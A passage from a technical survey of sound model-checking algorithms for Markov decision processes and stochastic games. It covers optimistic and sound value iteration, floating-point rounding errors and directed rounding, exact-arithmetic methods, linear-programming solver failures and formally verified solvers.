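| Sound value iteration | 1, on two lists | Exactly 0.5 |
| Optimistic value iteration | 13.2 million, almost all on one list | Bounds 10⁻⁶ apart |

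For probabilities, the test is valid even if the Bellman operator has several fixed points, so the algorithm can save memory by not removing end components. In Hartmanns and Kaminski's example, two states form an end component with a true value of 0.4, and the guess for them stays at 0.45 after any number of updates. The algorithm still obtains valid bounds of 0.479 and 0.519 for the starting state, whose true value is 0.5. For minimum expected rewards, however, end components without rewards can make the least fixed point itself wrong, so they must be removed first.

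However, optimistic value iteration may run for ever. A guess can be a correct upper bound without being inductive, like the values 14 and 10 in the reward example. Further updates give 16 and 7, then 13 and 8, then 14 and 6.5. The values approach 12 and 6, but one of them rises at every update, so the test never succeeds. Hartmanns and Kaminski know of such cases only with specially constructed guesses that their own rule could not have produced. Their implementation also abandons a test that takes more than ten times as many updates as the preceding run of value iteration. It terminated on every model they tried. If it did not terminate on some new model, it would return no answer rather than a false one.

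### Which method is fastest in practice

Quatmann and Katoen implemented sound value iteration in Storm and compared it with interval iteration on 130 combinations of model and property, with ε = 10⁻⁶. Sound value iteration needed fewer updates on almost all of them and was about 20% faster on average. It did particularly well on models that need many updates.

Both methods benefit from solving the model in parts. A topological variant splits the model into groups of states that can all reach each other. It solves the groups nearest the targets first, so it doesn't keep updating states whose values it already has. Baier and colleagues found that this often cut the number of multiplications by a factor of ten or more. With the same technique, sound value iteration was the fastest sound method in Quatmann and Katoen's tests and could compete with plain value iteration.

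Hartmanns and Kaminski then compared all the methods in mcsta, using 47 instances with probabilities and 47 with expected rewards. Optimistic value iteration seldom took more than twice as long as plain value iteration, and in most cases less than 50% longer. For probabilities, building and preprocessing the model took much of the time with mcsta's default preprocessing, so none of the three sound methods was clearly the fastest. When all three received the same preprocessed model and only the iteration was timed, the optimistic method was faster on all but six instances. For expected rewards, it was somewhat faster than sound value iteration and clearly faster than interval iteration, whose high upper bounds slowed it down.

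These results come from people testing their own algorithms, so an independent repetition is valuable. In *What is the Best Algorithm for Probabilistic Model Checking?*, Quatmann repeated the comparison between sound and optimistic value iteration in Storm with 374 queries. Both methods finished within two seconds on 285 of them, and 18 remained unsolved after half an hour. Optimistic value iteration was faster on the vast majority of the rest. Storm is written in a different programming language from mcsta, does more preprocessing and solves the model group by group, so the advantage does not depend on the details of one tool. Quatmann co-invented sound value iteration, but his result favours the competing method.

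The benchmarks contain few models like the slow chain, on which sound value iteration is millions of times faster. The average ranking may therefore be a poor guide for users who expect long random loops.

### Stochastic games

A stochastic game has two players, one trying to maximise the probability of reaching the target and the other trying to minimise it. Such games can model a controller that faces an attacker. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one of the players, who chooses the action there.

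Merging end components fails in these games because the states of a component can have different values, and a merged state can have only one. Suppose the maximising player owns state a and can move to b or take an exit that succeeds with probability 0.3. The minimising player owns b and can move to a or take an exit that succeeds with probability 0.1. Each player does best by taking the exit, so a has the value 0.3 and b has the value 0.1, although a and b form an end component.

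An earlier method for this problem, called deflating, looks for smaller sets within an end component whose states all have the same value, and lowers their upper bounds to the value of the maximising player's best exit. Finding these sets requires the values that the algorithm is trying to compute, so the method uses the current estimates and chooses the sets again as the estimates improve. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2023) extends the approach from reachability to total rewards and long-run average rewards, which previously had no sound stopping rule for games. The paper also gives a second solution that reduces the game to a sequence of MDPs, so any improvement in solving MDPs carries over to games.

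Sound value iteration is harder to adapt because deflating lowers the upper bounds of particular states, and sound value iteration doesn't store these bounds. It derives them from reach_k, stay_k and a value of u that all states share. Azeem and colleagues give a two-state example in which the bounds never improve if the maximising player is forced to take the exit that currently looks best. This exit alternates between the states, and each time, the state without the forced exit goes back to being undecided with probability 1. Their solution identifies the best exits of an end component and then, recursively, of the smaller components that remain. It also adds a "delay" action, which lets a state keep its old values when an update would make its upper bound worse.

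With these changes, sound value iteration works for turn-based games and for MDPs that still contain end components. On a small game with a random loop, it needs 2 updates, while interval iteration needs 685. Across the benchmarks, the prototype needs about as many updates as interval iteration. Azeem and colleagues present the work as a contribution to theory rather than a faster tool.

In concurrent games, both players choose at the same time, and the maximising player may have no best policy. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, illustrate this with a player who wants to run home while an opponent waits with a single snowball. She gets wet if she runs just as the opponent throws, but she can go home safely if the opponent throws while she is hiding. By running with probability ε > 0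 in each round, she gets home dry with probability 1−ε. She can make ε as small as she likes, but if she never runs she never gets home, so no policy achieves probability 1.

This breaks the methods for turn-based games, which rely on best policies. Grobelna and colleagues give the first correct stopping rule for concurrent games, based on upper bounds that converge to the true values. Two earlier attempts had failed. One was unsound because it sometimes returned "upper bounds" below the true value, and the mistake could not be fixed. The other did not converge when the game had end components. Even with a correct stopping rule, value iteration can need a number of updates that is doubly exponential in the size of the game.

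### Faults in published algorithms and their code

The failed attempts at concurrent games show that a published argument for soundness can be wrong. The algorithms for MDPs have a better record, but their descriptions and programs contain faults too. In the 2016 manuscript by Haddad and Monmege, the line of pseudocode that should replace the old values with the new ones does the reverse. A program that followed it literally would repeat the first update forever, so any programmer would soon notice. The proof for sound value iteration had a less visible gap. It requires the policy chosen in each update to be optimal, but according to Azeem and colleagues, the 2018 paper stated this requirement without proving that the algorithm meets it. They supplied the missing two-page proof.

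The published pseudocode for sound value iteration contains the omission mentioned earlier, which according to Kohlen and colleagues shows up on only 1 of 78 benchmark models. By contrast, mcsta's routine for expected rewards diverges on some inputs because of a bug in the program. The routine implements Baier and colleagues' version of interval iteration, which provably converges, but their proof covers the mathematical procedure and not the code that mcsta runs.

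## Rounding errors, directed rounding and exact fractions

The calculations in the previous section assumed exact arithmetic. Most model checkers use floating-point numbers, and rounding can push a computed bound past the true probability. A tool can prevent this by controlling the rounding direction, or by computing with fractions to avoid rounding altogether.

### Doubles and rounding to nearest

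Floating-point formats represent a number as d · 2ᵉ, where d has a fixed number of binary digits. The usual 64-bit format, called a double, uses 1 bit for the sign, 52 for d and 11 for the exponent e. This gives nearly 16 significant decimal digits. Doubles can represent 1/2 and 7/8 exactly, but not 1/10. Between 1/2 and 1, neighbouring doubles are 2⁻⁵³ (about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶) apart.

The IEEE 754 standard defines this format and requires every basic operation to give the same result as computing exactly and then rounding once. The default rounding mode picks the nearest double and, in a tie, the one whose last binary digit is 0. The other three modes round up, down, or towards zero.

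Rounding to nearest causes an error of at most half the distance between neighbouring floating-point numbers, but such errors can add up. In *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Hartmanns (2021) recalls an American Patriot missile battery that multiplied its clock count by a rounded value of 1/10. After 100 hours of operation, its estimate of an incoming missile's position was off by more than half a kilometre. The battery failed to intercept the missile, and 28 people died.

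Value iteration is less sensitive, since when computing probabilities it only adds and multiplies numbers between 0 and 1. In the slow chain from the earlier sections, which leaves its state with probability δ in each step, every update shrinks all earlier errors by the factor 1−δ. If each update adds a new rounding error of at most r, the total error never exceeds r/δ. For r = 10⁻¹⁶ and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is 10⁻¹⁰, which is small enough to ignore in an estimate. But a bound must lie on the correct side of the true value, and even the smallest error can violate that requirement.

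### One update in three-digit decimals

Suppose a computer keeps only three decimal digits. From some state, the model moves to the target with probability 1/3 and to a state with value 0.5 with probability 2/3. One update computes

1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 0.5 = 2/3.

The computer has to round both probabilities, then the product, then the sum.

| Rounding | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 · 0.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
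| To nearest | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.334 | 0.667 |
| Always down | 0.333 | 0.666 | 0.333 | 0.666 |
| Always up | 0.334 | 0.667 | 0.334 | 0.668 |

In the first row, the product is 0.3335, which rounds to 0.334 because ties go to the even last digit. The sum, 0.667, is greater than 2/3, so it is a false lower bound. If interval iteration rounds to nearest, it performs the same calculation for both bounds and returns the interval from 0.667 to 0.667, which looks exact but excludes the true value. Rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up gives 0.666 and 0.668, and 2/3 lies between them.

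The error also matters if the success probability must be at least 0.667. The system narrowly fails this requirement, but rounding to nearest makes it appear to pass. Given the bounds 0.666 and 0.668, a careful tool would report that it cannot decide whether the system passes.

### An error in the eighteenth digit

*Probabilistic Model Checking and Reliability of Results* (Wimmer, Kortus and colleagues, 2008) showed that real tools make this mistake. Its example is a Markov chain with six states and a small parameter γ. A run reaches the target either directly, with probability 1/2, or through three transitions that each have probability γ. All other runs end in a dead end. The probability of reaching the target is therefore 1/2 + γ³. For γ = 10⁻⁶ this is 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸, and the nearest double is 1/2. A tool that checks whether the probability is at most 1/2 returns "yes", although the correct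 answer is "no".

A difference of 10⁻¹⁸ can matter when the verdict is an intermediate step in a larger question. Wimmer and colleagues asked for the probability of moving, only through states marked c, to a state from which the target probability is at most 1/2. The chain has no state marked c, so a run can succeed only if the starting state itself meets this bound. It doesn't, so the correct answer is 0, but PRISM 3.1.1 and MRMC 1.2.2 both returned 1.

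Wimmer and colleagues then examined both programs and found four places where inexactness enters:

- Floating-point arithmetic rounds the result of each operation.
- The stopping rule ends the iteration before it reaches the true value.
- Some tools save memory with decision diagrams, which store equal values only once. The library that PRISM uses for this also merges values that differ by up to 10⁻¹².
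- For models in continuous time, the tools cut off an infinite sum after finitely many terms. This error has a known bound.

Such errors can matter even when the probabilities in a model are only estimates, though people sometimes use that as an excuse. Wimmer and colleagues reply that relying on estimates doesn't justify careless computation once everyone has agreed on the best available figures. The excuse is reasonable when a user only wants to know that a probability is about one half. But in their example, the correct verdict is the same for every positive γ, so uncertainty about γ cannot excuse a wrong verdict.

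Rounding can also change which transitions exist. In *Symbolic Model Checking of DTMCs with Exact and Inexact Arithmetic*, Wimmer, Kortus and colleagues (2007) describe a state that moves to the target with probability γ and otherwise stays where it is. For any positive γ, the chain reaches the target with probability 1. If γ rounds to 0, the target becomes unreachable and the computed probability is 0. They saw a similar error when they deliberately rounded to a few digits to try to save memory. For a protocol model with 131,072 states, the correct probability was about 0.968, but the program returned 0 with five or fewer decimal places. With ordinary doubles, the results on their benchmarks were within 10⁻¹⁰ of those from exact arithmetic, apart from two runs that did not finish within four hours.

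The problem outlasted the tools of 2008. Hartmanns tested a simplified version of the six-state chain on PRISM 4.7, Storm 1.6.4 and mcsta 3.1. All three gave the wrong verdict with at least one method that is sound in exact arithmetic:

- Storm was wrong by default and also when asked for a sound method.
- mcsta was wrong with interval iteration, sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration. With interval iteration it reported the bounds 0.5 and 0.5.
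- PRISM was wrong by default. With interval iteration, it was right for a requested precision of 10⁻¹¹ or looser and wrong for 10⁻¹² or stricter.

PRISM and Storm both gave the correct verdict when asked to compute with exact fractions.

Even with more digits, a small enough difference is lost. Many processors also offer an 80-bit format, which can distinguish 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸ from 1/2. But if the detour has two more transitions of probability γ, the difference shrinks to 10⁻³⁰, and the 80-bit format loses it too. Nine consecutive events of probability 0.01 also have a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so the individual probabilities need not be tiny. Protocols that retry a failed transmission several times produce such chains.

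### Rounding each bound in the safe direction

Wimmer and colleagues suggested computing an interval for each probability, but did not implement it. Hartmanns did so by changing the rounding inside interval iteration, which already maintains a lower and an upper list. The new version works as follows:

1. Keep each transition probability as a fraction of two whole numbers. When updating the lower list, divide them with rounding down. For the upper list, divide with rounding up.
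2. Round every product and sum down in the lower list and up in the upper list.
3. Round up when computing the gap between the lists, so that the iteration doesn't stop too early.
4. Return both bounds instead of the midpoint.

The bounds are valid because none of the numbers is negative. If two numbers are at or below their true values, so are their product and their sum, and rounding down can only lower them further. Taking the minimum or maximum over the actions doesn't change this. The same argument works in the other direction for the upper list. The Bellman operator contains no subtraction, which could break the bounds because subtracting a number that is too small gives a result that is too large. The preparatory search for dead ends and end components needs no changes, because it depends only on which transitions exist.

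To turn the bounds into a verdict, a tool also has to check whether the threshold lies between them and, if so, report "unknown". According to Hartmanns, none of the three model checkers appeared to do this at the time. On the six-state chain, all his versions with directed rounding returned "unknown", which is less informative than the correct "no" but not false.

### What directed rounding costs

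Processors support directed rounding, but older instructions take the rounding mode from a control register, so a program must change the register each time it switches between rounding down and rounding up. This slows the processor down, and a program that fails to restore the old mode can affect unrelated calculations. The newer AVX-512 instructions let a program specify the rounding direction in each operation. They also include an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, which suits the Bellman operator well.

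Java, C# and Python offer no control over the rounding mode. Because mcsta is written in C#, Hartmanns had to write the new routines in C and call them from the main program. Even in C, the GCC compiler can break the method when it optimises code. If the same expression occurs before and after a change of rounding mode, GCC may compute it once and reuse the result, although the second result should have been rounded differently. Hartmanns inspected the generated machine code to check that this had not happened.

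The simplest implementation updates both values of a state before moving to the next, so it changes the rounding mode twice per state in each iteration. Haddad and Monmege's 41-state chain needs 7 million iterations in mcsta, which means more than 500 million mode changes. Updating the whole lower list and then the whole upper list takes only two changes per iteration, but the program then uses the processor's memory less efficiently.

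Hartmanns measured the running times on 31 benchmark instances and four computers. The cost of safe rounding depended heavily on the processor, the operating system and the instructions:

- On an Intel laptop, changing the mode for every state roughly doubled the running time. When the program used the standard C library function for this, the slowdown was much larger.
- When the program updated one whole list after the other, safe rounding added almost nothing. But this order alone could take up to twice as long as updating both values of a state together.
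- With AVX-512, safe rounding had almost no effect on the running time.

Hartmanns expected the remaining overhead to almost disappear as more processors supported AVX-512. Only one of the four computers supported it, so the evidence for the best result comes from that machine alone.

### When the bounds stop moving

Directed rounding pushes both bounds away from the true value at every update. As the bounds approach that value, the updates shrink until rounding cancels them, so the bounds can stop moving while they are still further apart than the user requested. An algorithm that stops only at the requested precision would then run forever, so Hartmanns's version also stops when an iteration changes no value. In that case, the user gets a valid interval that is wider than requested.

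The slow chain with δ = 10⁻⁶ shows how wide the interval can be. In 32-bit single precision, neighbouring numbers just below 1/2 are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart. At a lower bound of 0.441, an exact update would add about 6 × 10⁻⁸, or twice that spacing. Rounding the probability, the product and the sum down cancels this gain, so the lower bound never gets past 0.441. The upper bound stops at 0.625 for the same reason. The true value of 0.5 lies between them, but the interval is too wide for most purposes.

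With doubles, the same calculation gives final bounds less than 10⁻⁹ apart, so a user who asked for 10⁻⁶ would not notice the gap. But the gap grows roughly in proportion to 1/δ, so for a much smaller δ it can exceed the requested precision even with doubles.

Hartmanns had hoped that single precision would save time as well as memory, since directed rounding makes it safe to use. In his tests it was no faster than double precision, and in several cases convergence slowed greatly or stopped.

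Directed rounding also makes it possible to prove a program correct. Hartmanns points out that such a proof is impossible for an implementation that rounds to nearest, because its bounds can be false. Kohlen and colleagues later verified an implementation that uses directed rounding.

### Why exact fractions grow

Some questions remain undecided however narrow the interval is. In the vehicle example, the minimum collision probability is exactly 1/2. If the rule allows at most 1/2, interval iteration in exact arithmetic brings the upper bound closer and closer to 1/2 but never reaches it. A tool that computes the exact value can answer at once.

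Giro (2014) notes in *Optimal Schedulers vs Optimal Bases* that if all the probabilities in an MDP are fractions, so are the results. Under an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, the probabilities solve a system of linear equations. Such a system can be solved using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which give fractions when applied to fractions. The number of digits in the solution can grow with the size of the model, but only polynomially.

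Value iteration makes poor use of this, because the intermediate values can be much longer than the final answer. In the vehicle example they are 1/3, 4/9, 13/27 and so on, with a denominator that triples at every update, while the answer is 1/2. On the slow chain with δ = 10⁻⁶, the value after k updates is

(10⁶ᵏ − 999,999ᵏ) / (2 · 10⁶ᵏ).

This fraction cannot be simplified, so each update adds six digits to the denominator. Interval iteration needs about 13.8 million updates for a precision of 10⁻⁶. By then the denominator has about 83 million digits, whereas a double always takes up 8 bytes.

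Processors have no instructions for long fractions, so software has to do the arithmetic and cancel common factors to keep the numbers as short as possible. In their 2007 report, Wimmer and colleagues compared doubles and fractions using a program that could switch between them. On their largest model, fractions took 6,677 seconds, compared with 2,078 for doubles, and used more than twice the memory. This case was comparatively easy because the question covered only the first 100 steps. For questions without a step limit, the program still used its iterative method, so fractions removed the rounding error but not the error from the stopping rule. In 2008, they wrote that exact arithmetic required too much computation to be practical.

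### Policy iteration with exact equations

Policy iteration avoids the long intermediate fractions of value iteration. It starts with any policy and solves the linear equations of the Markov chain under that policy. Then it checks in every state whether another action would give a better value, switches if so, and repeats both steps with the new policy. When no switch helps, the policy is optimal. Every round before that improves the policy, and there are only finitely many policies, so the algorithm terminates, although the number of rounds can be exponential.

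In the vehicle example, suppose the aim is to minimise the collision probability and the first policy coasts in s. The value of s is then 1. Braking would give

1/3 · 0 + 1/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 1 = 2/3,

so the algorithm switches to braking. The new equation is p = p/3 + 1/3, with the solution p = 1/2. Coasting would still give 1, so the algorithm stops with the exact answer.

Most of the work is in solving the equations. The standard exact method is Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time. Most coefficients start as zero because a typical state has only a few successors. Eliminating an unknown links states that had no direct transition between them, which replaces many of the zeros and makes the remaining fractions longer. Storm's exact mode limits both effects by solving the model one group of states at a time, as Hartmanns and Kaminski describe. Giro (2012), in *Efficient Computation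 of Exact Solutions for Quantitative Model Checking*, proposed starting from the policy found by an ordinary floating-point tool. If that policy is already optimal, solving the exact equations once is enough.

An approximate equation solver can make policy iteration unsound, even though policy iteration needs the values only to compare actions. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, published in March 2026, proves that this can happen even if each solution is correct to within ε. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues rewrote it from their 2023 paper, *A Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, which examined the main ways of solving MDPs.

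In the example from the proof, the starting state has two actions. Action a reaches the target with probability 0.1. Action b reaches the target or a dead end with probability δ/2 each and otherwise returns to the start. Always choosing b gives a probability of 1/2. But if the current policy chooses a, switching to b for one round gives only

δ/2 + (1−δ) · 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.4δ.

An ε-precise solver may report 0.1 + ε for a. If δ is less than 2.5ε, b then looks worse than a, so the algorithm keeps a and returns about 0.1 instead of 0.5. When the equations are solved exactly, b is better for every positive δ.

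### Rational search

Bauer, Mathur and colleagues introduced rational search in *Exact Quantitative Probabilistic Model Checking Through Rational Search* (2017). The method runs value iteration in fast floating-point arithmetic, finds a simple fraction close to each computed value, and uses exact arithmetic to test whether these fractions are the solution. If they are not, it continues iterating and tries again.

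In the vehicle example, suppose value iteration has reached 13/27, about 0.481, and the search looks for the fraction with the smallest denominator within 0.01 of this value. It finds 9/19. The exact test computes

1/3 · 9/19 + 1/3 = 28/57,

which differs from 9/19, or 27/57, so the candidate fails. One more update gives about 0.494. The simplest fraction within 0.01 is now 1/2, and it passes because 1/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/2.

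Passing the test proves the answer correct only if the Bellman operator has a single fixed point, so Storm's version of rational search always removes the end components first. On Wimmer and colleagues' chain, only the true values pass, so the test rejects any list that assigns the starting state 1/2, a natural guess.

The search can find a fraction only if the approximation is precise enough to single it out. Two different fractions with denominators of at most D can differ by as little as about 1/D², so the approximation needs about twice as many digits as the denominator. Doubles are therefore enough for denominators up to several tens of millions. For larger denominators, such as the 10¹⁸ in the answer for the six-state chain, the iteration itself needs more precise and slower arithmetic.

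### How the methods compare

For the revised guide, Hartmanns and colleagues selected 80 benchmark instances and allowed 15 minutes for each. Reference values were available for 71 of them, and on these they counted a result as wrong if its relative error exceeded 10⁻³. The table shows some of the results. Gurobi, HiGHS, SoPlex and Z3 solve linear programs, which encode the whole MDP as one optimisation problem.

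| Method | Arithmetic | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain value iteration (Storm) | Floating point | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Linear programming, Gurobi (Storm) | Floating point | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear programming, HiGHS (mcsta) | Floating point | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| Linear programming, SoPlex (Storm) | Exact | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Linear programming, Z3 (Storm) | Exact | 1 | 0 | 79 |
| Rational search (Storm) | Exact | 25 | 0 | 55 |
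| Policy iteration (Storm, solving in groups) | Exact | 50 | 0 | 30 |

Exact policy iteration solved twice as many instances as rational search. The comparison somewhat favours exact policy iteration, because solving in groups speeds up rational search too. Without groups, exact policy iteration solved only 27 instances. Starting from a policy found by value iteration, much as Giro had proposed, raised its total above 50.

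Exact arithmetic wasn't always slower. Policy iteration solved more instances when its equation solver used exact arithmetic than when the same solver used floating point. Hartmanns and colleagues suspect that rounding errors make the floating-point version switch back and forth between equally good actions. With some faster approximate equation solvers, policy iteration returned 3 to 10 wrong results.

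Exact methods are therefore practical for many models of moderate size, but value iteration still solves far more within the time limit. The ranking also depends on the models. Hartmanns and colleagues separately tested 200 MDPs from a runtime monitoring application. These MDPs contain many transitions back to the initial state. Value iteration gave wrong results on many of these models, and policy iteration and linear programming did clearly better.

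### Wrong answers from linear-programming solvers

A linear program for maximum reachability has one variable x(s) for each state. It minimises the sum of the variables subject to the constraint

x(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

for every non-target state s and every action a, with x = 1 at the targets and all values between 0 and 1. The constraints say that the list is inductive, so the smallest solution consists of the true probabilities. In theory the method is exact and takes only polynomial time, unlike value iteration and policy iteration, which can take exponential time.

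Most solvers, however, work in floating point and accept a solution that violates the constraints by less than some tolerance. The default tolerance in Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, is 10⁻⁶. On the slow chain, the constraint for s is x ≥ (1−δ)x + δ/2. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the value x = 0 violates it by 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a solver with this tolerance can accept 0 although the true value is 0.5. The usual stopping rule of value iteration leads to the same error.

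Hartmanns and colleagues constructed a family of small MDPs on which every floating-point solver they tried fails. They took Haddad and Monmege's chain, in which a run must move outward n times in a row to reach the target or the dead end, and added a second action, "jump", to each state along the way. Jumping leads directly to the target or the dead end with probability 1/2 each, so always jumping reaches the target with probability 1/2. The best policy jumps only in the last state before the dead end and moves outward everywhere else. It reaches the target with probability 2/3.

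When a solver starts from the policy of always jumping, moving has a clear advantage over jumping only in states near the target. The advantage roughly halves with each state further back, so at the starting state it is soon smaller than the tolerance. The solver then reports 1/2. With default settings, Gurobi was correct to within 0.01 only up to n = 18, where the model has 37 states. HiGHS, an open-source solver, was correct up to n = 22, and the best of the nine floating-point solvers up to n = 34. Policy iteration in floating point failed beyond n = 20. Storm's exact mode gave correct results, but took longer.

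Stricter tolerances help only a little. Gurobi and HiGHS gave identical results when Hartmanns and colleagues set them to the same tolerance:

| Tolerance | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest n with a correct result | 12 | 15 | 18 | 22 | 25 | 28 |

No tolerance is safe for every model. Making the tolerance ten times stricter gains only three or four states, and Gurobi doesn't accept values below 10⁻⁹.

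The 80 benchmark instances are better evidence of how often this happens in practice, since the family is artificial. In a second run with different settings, Gurobi gave nine wrong results with a tolerance of 10⁻³, one with 10⁻⁶ and none with 10⁻⁹. HiGHS gave two wrong results with its default of 10⁻⁷ but none with the looser 10⁻⁶, so a stricter setting isn't always better. Wrong results are rare with sensible settings, but the solver gives no warning when one occurs.

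SoPlex and Z3 can solve linear programs exactly, but they finished very few of the benchmarks. SoPlex starts with a floating-point phase even in exact mode. This phase usually saves time, but it led to crashes on numerically difficult models.

### What exact arithmetic leaves unsolved

After his work on directed rounding, Hartmanns wrote that programming faults were the only remaining cause of wrong results. In the revised guide's experiments on the 80 instances, Storm's versions of optimistic value iteration, sound value iteration and interval iteration returned no wrong results, while mcsta's versions of the same algorithms returned 2, 13 and 12 respectively. Hartmanns and colleagues believe that faults in mcsta's code for merging end components are at least partly responsible. Computing with fractions would not fix such faults, because a program that merges the wrong states solves the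 wrong model, even if its arithmetic is exact.

Fractions also cannot always express the answer. In models with continuous time, the probability of an event within t seconds involves terms of the form e^(−λt), which are irrational for almost all values of t. Wimmer and colleagues point out that exact arithmetic can then only approximate the result, though to any desired precision, so the tool still has to report bounds.

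Exactness can also be lost before the solver starts. Suppose a tool reads the braking vehicle's three probabilities of 1/3 as doubles and only then converts them into fractions. The double nearest to 1/3 is (2⁵⁴ − 1)/(3 · 2⁵⁴), so the three probabilities add up to slightly less than 1. Solving the equation exactly then gives a collision probability of

6,004,799,503,160,661 / 12,009,599,006,321,323.

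This is the exact answer for the rounded model, and it is slightly below 1/2. If a rule requires the collision probability to be strictly less than 1/2, the tool reports that the vehicle complies, although the true probability is exactly 1/2. To avoid such errors, Hartmanns had to change the code that builds the model as well as mcsta's solver, so that the fractions the user wrote are kept.

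## Solvers proved correct in a proof assistant

Directed rounding and exact fractions remove numerical errors but not bugs. A verified solver has a machine-checked proof that its output is correct for every permitted input. Testing can't establish this because it covers only the inputs tried.

Stating such a theorem requires a mathematical definition of the right answer, a definition of what each instruction of the program does, and a list of the conditions that an input must meet. Researchers then write the proof in a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL. Its automation fills in many of the details, but a fault in the automation cannot produce a false theorem as long as the kernel works properly, because the kernel rejects flawed proofs. People must still judge whether the definitions are right, since the kernel would accept a valid proof about the wrong quantity if someone defined "reachability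 probability" wrongly.

In the thesis *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler (2025) names several large programs verified in a proof assistant, including the operating-system kernel seL4, a C compiler and a model checker for systems without probabilities. Verified software for MDPs came later, and few early efforts produced a program fast enough for practical use.

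### From Markov models to graph algorithms

Reachability probabilities are defined over infinite runs, so formalizing them in a proof assistant first requires a probability space of infinite runs for every policy. *Markov chains and Markov decision processes in Isabelle/HOL* (Hölzl, 2017) constructs these spaces for Markov chains and MDPs, including models with infinitely many states. Later Isabelle/HOL proofs about solvers build on these definitions.

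Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023), in a paper with the same title as the thesis, verified programs for planning problems, including versions of value iteration and policy iteration. These programs maximise discounted rewards, for which the size of the last change gives a safe stopping rule, so the work did not solve the harder problem of reachability. The programs computed with exact fractions and could not compete with floating-point tools. To make them more practical, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz combined them with unverified floating-point solvers.

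Hartmanns, Kohlen and Lammich began to replace parts of the model checker mcsta with verified code. *Fast Verified SCCs for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2023) covers the algorithm that splits a model into groups of states that can all reach each other. Earlier verified programs for this task were orders of magnitude slower than unverified ones, but the new one was about as fast as the code it replaced. *Efficient Formally Verified Maximal End Component Decomposition for MDPs* (2024), by the same researchers, gives the first machine-checked proof of an algorithm that finds maximal end components. The verified code again ran about as fast as mcsta's own.

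Unlike graph algorithms such as these, interval iteration involves rounding and convergence. It updates a lower and an upper bound for every state. Kohlen and colleagues verified it in 2025, from the mathematical definition of an MDP down to low-level code.

### The proof on real numbers

Kohlen and colleagues first proved the algorithm correct for real numbers, without rounding. Soundness is the easier part and follows from the monotonicity argument given earlier for interval iteration. It holds for every finite MDP.

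Convergence requires merging the end components first. The proof then follows Haddad and Monmege's level-based argument and gives the same upper bound on the number of updates. It assumes that the smallest positive transition probability is below 1, which excludes models where every action has only one possible outcome, but a graph search can solve those.

The formal proof also had to fill gaps in the published one. When merging end components for minimum probabilities, Haddad and Monmege claimed without details that each policy in the merged model has a counterpart in the original with the same probability, and vice versa. Kohlen and colleagues instead proved that, for every n, the minimum probability of reaching the target within n steps is the same in both models, which directly implies equality without a step limit.

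The printed summary of the convergence proof in their own paper contains an equation that is false in general, which shows why a machine check is useful. In the vehicle example, the equation says that the lowest probability of parking within two steps plus the lowest probability of a collision within two steps equals the lowest probability of having either parked or collided. Coasting makes the probability of parking 0, and braking makes the probability of a collision 4/9, so the sum is 4/9. The lowest probability of having either parked or collided is 8/9, which differs from the sum because no single policy achieves both minima.

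The theorem is still true. A correct argument considers both events under the single policy that makes a collision least likely. Isabelle's kernel would reject the printed equation, so the machine-checked proof must avoid it.

### From mathematics to low-level code

Stepwise refinement connects this mathematics to a fast program. It starts from a specification and adds implementation details one at a time. Each addition comes with a proof that the more detailed program returns only results the less detailed one allows. Together, these proofs show that the final program meets the specification.

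The specification is the soundness condition from the first section, so it allows any two lists that bound the true probabilities from below and above. The next version is a loop that updates both lists and may stop after any round. Since the bounds are valid after every round, the soundness proof doesn't depend on the stopping test. The loop updates the lists in place, so each state's update uses the new values of states updated earlier in the round. This speeds up convergence and keeps the bounds valid.

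Another refinement replaces the mathematical MDP by the arrays that mcsta uses. If s, z and t have the numbers 0, 1 and 2, the vehicle example becomes

St = [0, 2, 3, 4]

Tr = [0, 3, 4, 5, 6]

Br = [1, 0, 2, 2, 1, 2]

Pr = [1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1, 1]

together with the numbers of the dead end (1) and the target (2). St gives the position in Tr of each state's first action, counting from 0. Tr gives the position in Br of each action's first successor. Br lists the successors, and Pr lists their probabilities. Coasting is the second action of s, so its entry in Tr is 3, and position 3 of Br holds state 2, the collision. One wrong index could send the program to the wrong successor, and a proof about the mathematical algorithm alone would not exclude this.

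A tool called sepref then translates the program into LLVM, an intermediate language that compilers for C and Rust can also produce, and proves the translation correct. For example, it can turn halving a natural number into shifting its binary digits by one place. Because 64-bit integers have an upper limit and natural numbers don't, the translation can add conditions, such as a maximum list length. The proofs also rule out memory faults, such as using memory the program has already released.

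### Replacing real numbers by bounds

The remaining problem is to replace real numbers with floating-point numbers. Other verification tools compute bounds on the rounding error, but according to Kohlen and colleagues, they offer little or no support for nested loops like those in interval iteration.

Kohlen and colleagues avoid this error analysis. In the lower list, they replace each real number r with a float f and prove only that f is at most r, nonnegative, and not NaN, the special value for undefined results. In the upper list, f must be at least r instead of at most r.

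They then need to prove that each operation preserves these properties. The most important operation computes a · b + c and rounds once, down for the lower list and up for the upper one. It shows why the restrictions are necessary:

- With negative floats, −2 would be a lower bound for 1, but (−2) · (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1 · 1.
- Multiplying 0 by infinity gives NaN, so b must be positive and finite. In interval iteration b is a transition probability, which meets this condition.

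The table shows the values of s in the vehicle example on a computer that keeps three decimal digits. The computer rounds 1/3 down to 0.333 for the lower list and up to 0.334 for the upper list.

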